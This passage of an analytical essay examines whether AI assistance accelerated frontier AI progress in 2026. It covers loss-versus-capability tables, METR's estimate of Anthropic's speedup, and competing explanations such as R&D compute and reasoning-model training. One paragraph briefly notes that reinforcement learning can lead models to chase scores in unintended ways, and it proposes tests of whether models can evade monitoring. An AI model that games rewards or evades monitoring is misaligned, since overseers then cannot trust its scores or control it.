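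Anthropic's data support the idea that loss and capability can move separately. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve on December 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. IT之家 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
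|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. An effective-compute figure based only on loss would have missed most of this progress.

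Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to how low their loss may go until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Such a limit covers better chips, larger budgets and better pretraining methods together, so regulators would not need to know how much each contributed. But it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, or rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores in unintended ways. He would combine capability scores with other checks, including auditors who work inside the companies and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

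According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not, but the evidence is weak because the companies measure loss on different text.

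### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR investigated Anthropic's progress directly from August to October 2026. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, according to the report as quoted by Mowshowitz.

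The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Without the latest of these, the company's own figure had been 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises this as "More compute is not the driver," which overstates the finding. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, it still contributed to progress, and only the additional speed needs another explanation.

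METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this number is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% applies only to the increase in speed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase makes up 47% of the current pace, so Anthropic's use of AI would account for 80% of that, or about 38% of the current pace.

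Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual employees.

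#### Compute for research

Training compute is only part of a laboratory's compute, and the rest may have mattered more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them with. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ research labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

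If labour and compute are each twice what they would have been on the old trend, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that doubling and compute for 45%. Doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under 50%, and concludes that this favours regulations that restrict R&D compute.

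But AI's lower share does not mean it mattered less as a cause. By Tadepalli's own account, Anthropic would have bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful. Without AI, the company would have had less labour and less reason to buy the compute, and the additional labour would have achieved less without that compute. Removing either AI or the compute could therefore remove more than its share of the acceleration, which matters more for policy than how the credit is divided.

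#### A delayed effect of reasoning models

Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than from more compute or AI agents doing research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's need not be due to agents either.

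This fits METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025. It is less convincing for the most recent models if, as METR believes, AI's contribution has grown over time. The two explanations also overlap, because AI assistance could have helped Anthropic expand its reinforcement learning.

Google DeepMind's account of its own progress changed within weeks. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up and credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The News International reported that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Companies see far more of the evidence than outsiders do, but even they may be unable to separate the causes reliably.

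### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition to OpenAI's loss curve would be the training compute, number of parameters and amount of text behind each point. If compute rose sharply in early 2026, the backlog explanation would become much more likely. If compute rose no faster than before, better methods or data would have to explain most of the drop in loss.

OpenAI could also use its 2025 and 2026 methods to train small models of several sizes, much as laboratories already do before a large run. If the newer methods have the same advantage at every size, forecasters can reasonably multiply compute by a single efficiency factor. If the advantage grows with size, part of the apparent algorithmic progress depends on having more compute. Repeating the tests with old and new training text would show how much of the gain came from data.

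Research records could show when someone first tested each important improvement. On gw's account, many of the methods behind the 2026 models should date from 2024 and 2025. If automation was the main cause, more of them should be recent, and AI systems should have proposed or developed a large share of them. Measuring loss per byte on several kinds of text, not only OpenAI's code, would reveal most measurement artefacts.

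To test these explanations, outsiders would need separate yearly figures for the compute Anthropic uses on pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and the AI agents that help with research. METR saw training compute figures for many of these areas, but the public did not. A jump in reinforcement learning compute in late 2025, before AI agents contributed much, would support nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic could test Tadepalli's explanation by randomly assigning teams either more compute or more AI assistance and comparing their progress.

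Future trends in loss will provide some evidence about what caused OpenAI's acceleration, even without new disclosures about compute. If most of the acceleration came from a backlog of research and spare chips, the fall in loss should slow again once the company has used them up. If AI systems are increasingly responsible, the fast decline could continue or steepen even if compute grows no faster. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because loss also falls more slowly as it approaches its unknown floor.
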